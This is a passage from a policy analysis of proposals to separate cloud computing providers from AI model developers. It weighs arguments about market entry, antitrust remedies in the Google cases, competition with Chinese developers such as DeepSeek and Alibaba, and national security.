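The two claims are partly about different things. A startup can adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for a modest sum, but training a frontier model costs billions. A count of 250 models includes both kinds, and it doesn't show how many of the 94 companies could take customers from Google or OpenAI.

It also does not show how many stayed independent. CCIA named Character.AI among its "top-tier AI startups" in March 2025, but Google had hired the company's founders seven months earlier, in a deal that Barnett values at about $2.5 billion. Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection in March 2024, less than a year after joining Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round. Barnett thinks the cost of building models may explain both deals. If so, they are evidence that startups find it harder to survive in the market than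 to enter it.

Some of the newest entrants are hyperscalers. In June 2026, Microsoft released seven models of its own, including models for coding and voice generation, and Amazon plans to keep developing its models partly to control costs, Lu reports. This partly supports the critics, since separation would force out companies that are adding to competition. But it also worsens the conflict of interest, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest suppliers are now investing more in competing products.

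Developers have more suppliers than they used to. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and has also worked with Oracle and Google Cloud. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX adds another large source of capacity. But SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, so Anthropic has the same kind of conflict there. Anthropic's two largest computing deals are still with Google and Amazon.

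Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge. The best of them, mostly Chinese, are now months behind the frontier, which is close enough for many uses. But customers have been slow to switch. Researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech found that closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Those shares imply that closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use, so part of the revenue gap reflects the low prices that make open-weight models a competitive threat.

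Brookings attributes the gap to lock-in, in which applications come to depend on one model's features and become expensive to move. Better quality could also explain some of it. Either way, the figures are weak evidence for separation, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell closed models, and their customers would be just as locked in if no cloud provider owned a model developer.

Critics of separation claim both that only giants can fund frontier models and that entry is easy. Barnett offers their best way to reconcile the two, arguing that cloud providers' money makes entry possible. Building a frontier model is too expensive for most newcomers, but hyperscalers lower the barrier because each wants promising developers on its own cloud. The deals made since Barnett wrote fit this account fairly well. Amazon has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and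 Mistral.

But on this account, new competitors enter with the help of companies they may later threaten. A hyperscaler has less reason to fund a developer that might replace its own models, and more reason to hire that developer's founders. The argument therefore depends on hyperscalers competing with each other, so that a developer turned down by one can go to another. A law that separated ownership but allowed passive stakes would preserve most of the benefit of their investment.

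### Case-by-case enforcement

Critics generally want antitrust authorities to deal with specific abuses as they arise. CCIA would handle exclusive partnerships and the hoarding of inputs this way, and it warns against "blanket prohibitions on vertical integration." The International Center for Law & Economics endorses an earlier paper by Barnett that objects to presuming large technology firms' practices are harmful unless the firms prove otherwise. Separation would go further by prohibiting a combination even if the firm proved it harmless.

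After proving that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department sought structural remedies that included the sale of the Chrome browser. Judge Amit Mehta refused to order them in September 2025. He wrote that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used those assets to impose its illegal restraints. He instead banned exclusive deals for default placement and made Google share some search data with rivals.

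Generative AI "changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote in the ruling, and he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search developer had been in decades. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) is more skeptical, noting that Google still had about 90 percent of the traditional search market and, by one study's estimate, 373 times ChatGPT's search volume. The ruling is an uncertain precedent for cloud and models because the AI developers Mehta saw as a check on Google's power in search need access to computing power to compete.

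The advertising technology case is a closer parallel, because Google owned successive stages of a supply chain and favored itself. The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the software that publishers use to manage ad space (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*). Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google unlawfully tied the two together. But in a decision that became public on September 16, 2026, she ruled that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed," according to *Google Ad Tech Remedies Show Need for Legislation* (Gallaher, 2026). She relied instead on conduct rules, including one that prevents Google from requiring publishers that use its software to use its exchange as well.

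Critics can fairly say that if a judge preferred conduct rules even after a finding of abuse, Congress should hesitate to order a breakup before any such finding. But how much weight the judge's preference deserves depends on the evidence the court had. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton argued in an interview that Google told the court its systems were nearly impossible to separate, and that the government lacked the engineering expertise to answer (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). Courts also have to fit a remedy to a proven violation, while Congress can set a rule for an industry without one, as it did when it separated railroads from coal mines.

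Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, reply in *Too little, too late* that this kind of enforcement cannot keep up with fast-moving technology markets. The search case took nearly five years from complaint to remedy, and appeals could last until 2028. At that pace, a case filed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not produce a remedy until the autumn of 2027.

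Critics can answer that delay sometimes prevents mistakes. A remedy designed in 2020 would not have accounted for chatbots, and one designed in 2025 for Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI would have been out of date by the following April. But a developer that loses access to chips during a shortage cannot wait five years for a judgment. Baer and Wheeler themselves propose behavioral standards, fixed in advance, that would give developers fair access to data and computing power, an approach much closer to a non-discrimination rule than to separation.

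## Would separation help Chinese competitors?

Critics also warn that separation would help China, whatever its effect on domestic competition. They argue that frontier models need enormous amounts of money and computing power, and that large, integrated American companies supply much of both. In their view, a law that split those companies but left their Chinese competitors whole would shrink America's lead in AI.

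### Who makes the argument

Coniglio (2025), who directs antitrust policy at ITIF, defended existing American antitrust law in written testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee in April 2025. He mentioned China there mainly when comparing American and European growth. He was more explicit in his spoken remarks at the same hearing, *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends in Innovation*, warning that importing European-style competition policy risked "ultimately benefiting China in its own quest for AI dominance."

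In *Tip of the Iceberg*, published by ITIF in October 2025, Aka reported that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024. Aka argues that smaller companies could not survive a long price war against state-backed Chinese firms. The main example is solar panels, where Chinese manufacturers gained more than 80 percent of global production after years of selling below cost.

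The R Street Institute made a similar case in July 2025, a week after the White House released its AI Action Plan. It complained that antitrust agencies were trying to dismantle the companies leading American AI development, which had committed $320 billion to AI for that year.

All three argued against something broader than separating cloud and model businesses. Coniglio opposed heavy-handed antitrust enforcement. Aka opposed breakups of large technology companies in general, along with taxes and fines. R Street objected to the government's cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple and its investigation of Microsoft.

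The sources are also less independent than they look. R Street takes its main historical example from ITIF's president, and the Center for Data Innovation is part of ITIF. The center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) presents Congress with a choice between two coalitions, one that wants to curb large technology companies and constrain the pace of AI, and another that wants to strengthen American leadership. That framing assumes the point in dispute, because supporters of separation think curbing the hyperscalers would strengthen American leadership.

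### Europe as a warning

As evidence, Coniglio compares the United States and Europe over forty years. He says the United States deregulated, focused its antitrust law on consumer welfare and kept its share of global wealth despite China's rise, while Europe protected competitors, "missed the digital revolution" and lost about half of its share. He gives no figures or source for either share.

Even if the shares are right, they do not isolate the effect of competition policy. A region's share can fall while the region grows. If Europe's wealth doubled while the world's quadrupled, Europe's share would halve. America's steadier share could reflect many differences besides competition policy. Europe's population grew more slowly, its startups had less venture capital, and they had to expand across many languages and national legal systems. A better test would compare similar industries before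 and after a change in competition rules.

The timing also fits Coniglio's argument poorly. He names the European Union's Digital Markets Act as an example of policies he opposes, but its main obligations took effect only in March 2024, too late to explain four decades of decline. The forty years of American success he describes began just after the breakup of AT&T, one of the largest divestitures in history.

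Coniglio also cites studies that find an "inverted U," in which innovation rises as an industry moves from many competitors to a few big ones, then falls as the industry approaches monopoly. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the same pattern in support of more competition. The pattern has little bearing on separation, because it concerns how many companies compete at one stage of an industry, and splitting AWS from Nova would leave the number of clouds and developers unchanged.

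### Does scale require integration?

Aka's $227 billion figure is a poor measure of what separation would put at risk. It covers all research spending by the five companies, including work on phones and headsets. Two of the five, Apple and Meta, are not hyperscalers.

Aka also says that this spending "approaches" the more than $450 billion that the Chinese government allocated to research in 2023, but it is about half that amount. The Chinese figure also appears to be the country's total research spending, by companies as well as the state, so it would be fairer to compare it with all American research spending than with five companies' budgets.

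The effect of separation depends on how much of the American spending would disappear, and most of it would probably continue. Corrigan points out that a breakup turns parts of a company into separate businesses, so much of the capacity to develop AI would remain in the economy. AWS would keep its data centers, and the engineers who built Gemini would still know how to train models.

Separation poses a greater threat to the flow of profits inside each company. Aka describes how earnings from AWS and Google's advertising pay for research that outside investors might not fund. Amazon's devices division, which makes Alexa products, lost over $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Separation would stop AWS's profits from funding Amazon's Nova models. If Google gave up its cloud instead of its models, its advertising could still fund Gemini, except under Jayapal's plan, which would also separate AI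 from search.

Scale does not always depend on common ownership. In one of Aka's own examples, OpenAI got the computing power to train GPT-4 through its partnership with Microsoft.

R Street's historical example is Xerox, which lost its lead in copiers to Japanese companies after a long antitrust case. R Street concedes that American consumers got lower prices. The 1975 settlement made Xerox license its patents to competitors but did not split the company.

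A similar remedy had a very different result at AT&T. A 1956 settlement made the company license more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Corrigan cites research that found a 15 percent increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, and notes that the settlement has been credited with starting the American semiconductor industry. The settlement was also closer to structural separation than the Xerox remedy was, because it barred AT&T from entering industries outside telecommunications. The two cases suggest that a remedy's effect on national competitiveness depends heavily on which companies are ready to take advantage of it. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would be at least as well placed to do so as any Chinese developer.

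### Alibaba and DeepSeek

China's leading AI developers don't all share an owner with a large cloud business, which suggests that common ownership of clouds and models isn't essential. Alibaba, like Google, owns both a large cloud business and a family of leading models, called Qwen. But DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought its own chips and built its own computing clusters, and had no large cloud provider as a parent. By early 2025, in Corrigan's account, DeepSeek's models rivaled American ones in performance and beat them on price.

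The United States has the same mixture. Google is integrated, while OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without belonging to a hyperscaler. The evidence from both countries therefore suggests that access to large amounts of computing power matters more than any one form of ownership.

DeepSeek is imperfect evidence for separation because it trained models on computers that it or its parent controlled. Ramzanali's exemption for private clouds would allow that, but Jayapal's ban on owning both infrastructure and AI systems could make an American company with the same arrangement illegal.

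America's lead in computing power looks larger than its lead in models, which is a matter of months. Ramzanali cites 2025 research showing that the three hyperscalers operated about six in ten of the world's AI data centers, although that count doesn't reflect how powerful each one is. Corporate structure probably explains little of this lead. Separation would leave in place the American export controls that have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, even for companies that own a cloud, such as Alibaba.

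Critics can worry that disruption from separation would erode a lead of months over Chinese competitors, even if it did no lasting harm. Managers and engineers would have to divide staff, contracts and software within the twelve months that Ramzanali's bill allows. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to scale.

But the national lead depends only on the best American developer. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and a breakup delays Gemini by six months. If OpenAI or Anthropic stays at the frontier, the American lead is still six months. It shrinks only if the law slows every leading American developer. Jayapal's plan comes closer to doing that than a simple split of Google would, because it would also stop hyperscalers from holding shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and might stop those two from owning data centers.

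Other factors besides ownership also affect how fast AI develops. In September 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A pause in frontier development could shrink the United States' lead more than a delay at Google alone.

### Whom would an American rule bind?

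An American law could apply to Chinese companies that sell in the United States. Under Jayapal's plan, no AI company could do business in the country without a federal charter, according to her office's press release (Swenson, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself, and all charters would need reapproval every ten years, Broadband Breakfast reports. Alibaba would have to get Congress's approval and choose between its cloud and Qwen. It would more likely leave the American market, so the plan could protect American companies from Chinese competition within the United States.

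The critics are right that the rule would be lopsided abroad. If Amazon had to sell off Nova, it would lose Nova in every country, while Alibaba could go on selling its cloud and Qwen together in Indonesia or Brazil. How much this would hurt American companies depends on how much they gain from owning both the cloud and the models, and there is little evidence of large gains from designing models and infrastructure together. A customer in Jakarta could still rent servers from AWS and buy access to Claude from Anthropic.

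Ramzanali's bill could put AWS at a disadvantage to Alibaba abroad. Its wording suggests that it would end AWS's resale of other companies' models. If so, AWS could no longer match Alibaba's ability to offer a foreign customer cloud services and models in one contract. Congress could remove this disadvantage by letting cloud providers resell models they do not own.

Open-weight models also complicate enforcement in the United States. An American company can download Qwen and run it on its own servers without buying anything from Alibaba. Under Jayapal's plan, it is unclear whether publishing a model for anyone to download would count as doing business in the United States. If it did not, Alibaba could keep Qwen's American users without separating its cloud and model businesses.

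Chinese companies also face antitrust enforcement at home. Aka says that China's antitrust rules encourage scale, but in 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for pressuring merchants to sell only on its platforms. The fine was a penalty for conduct, however, and Alibaba kept its cloud business.

### The security case against concentration

Supporters of separation also cite national security, arguing that the United States already depends too heavily on a few companies. Ramzanali notes that problems at hyperscalers have grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. After the SolarWinds cyberattack, Russian hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's Azure to get into networks at the Defense, Energy and Treasury departments, among others. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used staff in China to support a cloud product that the Defense Department relied on.

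Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a cyberattack, a storm or an employee's mistake at one cloud provider could shut down dozens of AI applications, and that their owners could not easily restart them on another cloud. They add that if the military relied on a single model for many tasks, one flaw in it could have deadly effects.

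These are good reasons to worry about concentration but weaker reasons to separate clouds from models. If AWS became independent, the same customers would still depend on the same data centers. Ramzanali's other proposals address the problem more directly by making it easier to move data and software between clouds and by designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure. Separation might indirectly reduce dependence on a single model by helping more developers survive.

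Corrigan's security argument is about innovation. Large companies spend more on research, but they tend to improve existing products and may hold back inventions that threaten their business. AT&T, for instance, developed the answering machine and the speakerphone but did not release them. Corrigan fears that American AI could become a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers all build ever-larger models and miss other approaches. Corrigan thinks this is why DeepSeek's cheaper methods surprised them, and that a more diverse American industry might have produced such a competitor first.

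DeepSeek is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Corrigan also says that American export controls forced DeepSeek to find a more efficient approach. American developers could buy far more chips, so they had less reason to economize, and separating clouds from models would not have changed that.

Officials concerned about China do not always oppose antitrust enforcement. Ferguson (2025), then chairman of the FTC, said the AI race had reached a decisive moment and called in the same speech for an "enforcement-forward competition framework." He also praised deregulation, and he did not endorse separation.

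Critics answer that national security also depends on large, well-funded suppliers. Aka notes that the Pentagon adapts technology that companies have already spent billions developing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the three hyperscalers restricted services to sanctioned customers and kept supporting Ukrainian agencies. Corrigan, who favors more competition, concedes that this view has "some merit" and that American leadership in AI would almost certainly suffer if the big companies' dominance declined.

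But the Ukraine example shows the value of large clouds, and AWS could have done the same without owning Nova. To make the security case against separation, critics would need to show that common ownership of clouds and models makes models safer from attack or more useful to the military. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that integrating chips with the layers above them may bring substantial benefits. They also warn that companies' technical arguments for integration are hard to separate from their financial interest in it, and they would give a regulator the power to collect the technical information needed to judge those arguments.
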